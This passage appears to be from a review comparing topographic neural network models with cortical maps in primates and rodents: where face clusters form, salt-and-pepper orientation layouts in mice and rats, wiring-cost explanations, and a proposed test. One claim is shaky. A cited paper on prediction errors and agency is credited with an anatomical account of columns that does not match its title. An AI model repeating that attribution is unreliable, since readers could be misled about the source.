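In most topographic networks, chance determines where face clusters form. Every unit in the All-TNN's last layer receives input from the whole image, so nothing ties a face cluster to any part of the visual field. The 2024 TDANN has coarse retinotopy in its late layer, but its place patch sits in the middle of the sheet, and Margalit and colleagues leave the bias of face regions towards central vision to future work. The exception is the 2025 network by Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, whose retinotopic input fixed the positions of face and scene clusters much as Arcaro and colleagues propose for the brain. Viewing size could not separate faces from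 objects in that network, and the cases of hands and words suggest the same limit for the monkey and human data.

### Mice and rats

Mouse V1 neurons have preferred orientations, but *Development and matching of binocular orientation preference in mouse V1* finds that the preferences of nearby cells are uncorrelated, an arrangement known as salt-and-pepper. Rats also lack an orientation map. Pinwheels are therefore not necessary for detecting edges, and any theory that derives them from the needs of vision alone has to explain why rodents can see without them.

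Brain size might explain why some species lack pinwheels, since a small brain has less wiring to save. *A simpler primate brain* reports that the marmoset, a small monkey, has pinwheels, but its brain is still many times larger than a mouse's, so this finding neither confirms nor rules out the explanation.

Koulakov and Chklovskii's wiring calculations can account for species with and without maps, because in them a map saves wire only when neurons connect preferentially to others with similar preferences. On this view, the mouse's layout saves wire as well as the cat's does, but its neurons need different connections. The explanation depends on evidence about which neurons connect to each other in each species, and it leaves open why the species need different connections. *Minimization of prediction errors during cerebral embryogenesis and the emergence of agency* instead attributes the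 presence of columns to anatomy, specifically to how cleanly patchy long-range connections separate from short-range ones.

Rodent cortex is also partly ordered. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* describes clusters of neurons that favour the same eye, and rats have similar clusters that emerge before their eyes open. One model of such clusters requires many incoming fibres to sample the same point of the visual field. This implies a link between eye preference and the retinotopic map, which the researchers could not confirm in mice. A rule for rodents would have to order eye preference and leave orientation preference scattered. The topographic networks described here receive a single image, so they have no eye preference to order.

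The All-TNN with its spatial weight set to zero has a salt-and-pepper orientation map and recognises photographs slightly better than the smooth versions. A modeller can therefore imitate the orientation map of a mouse or a monkey by choosing the spatial weight, but this does not explain why the two species' maps differ.

A more informative test would keep the loss weight fixed and change something that differs between the animals. Shrinking the sheet of the 2024 TDANN would probably not remove its map, because the relative loss depends very little on absolute distance and so favors order about as strongly in a tiny sheet as in a large one. Giving each image position far fewer units might remove the map, since a small pool has less room for a full set of smoothly ordered orientations. If the map broke up below some number of units per position, the model would predict which species have pinwheels,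 and anatomists could check the prediction by counting cells.
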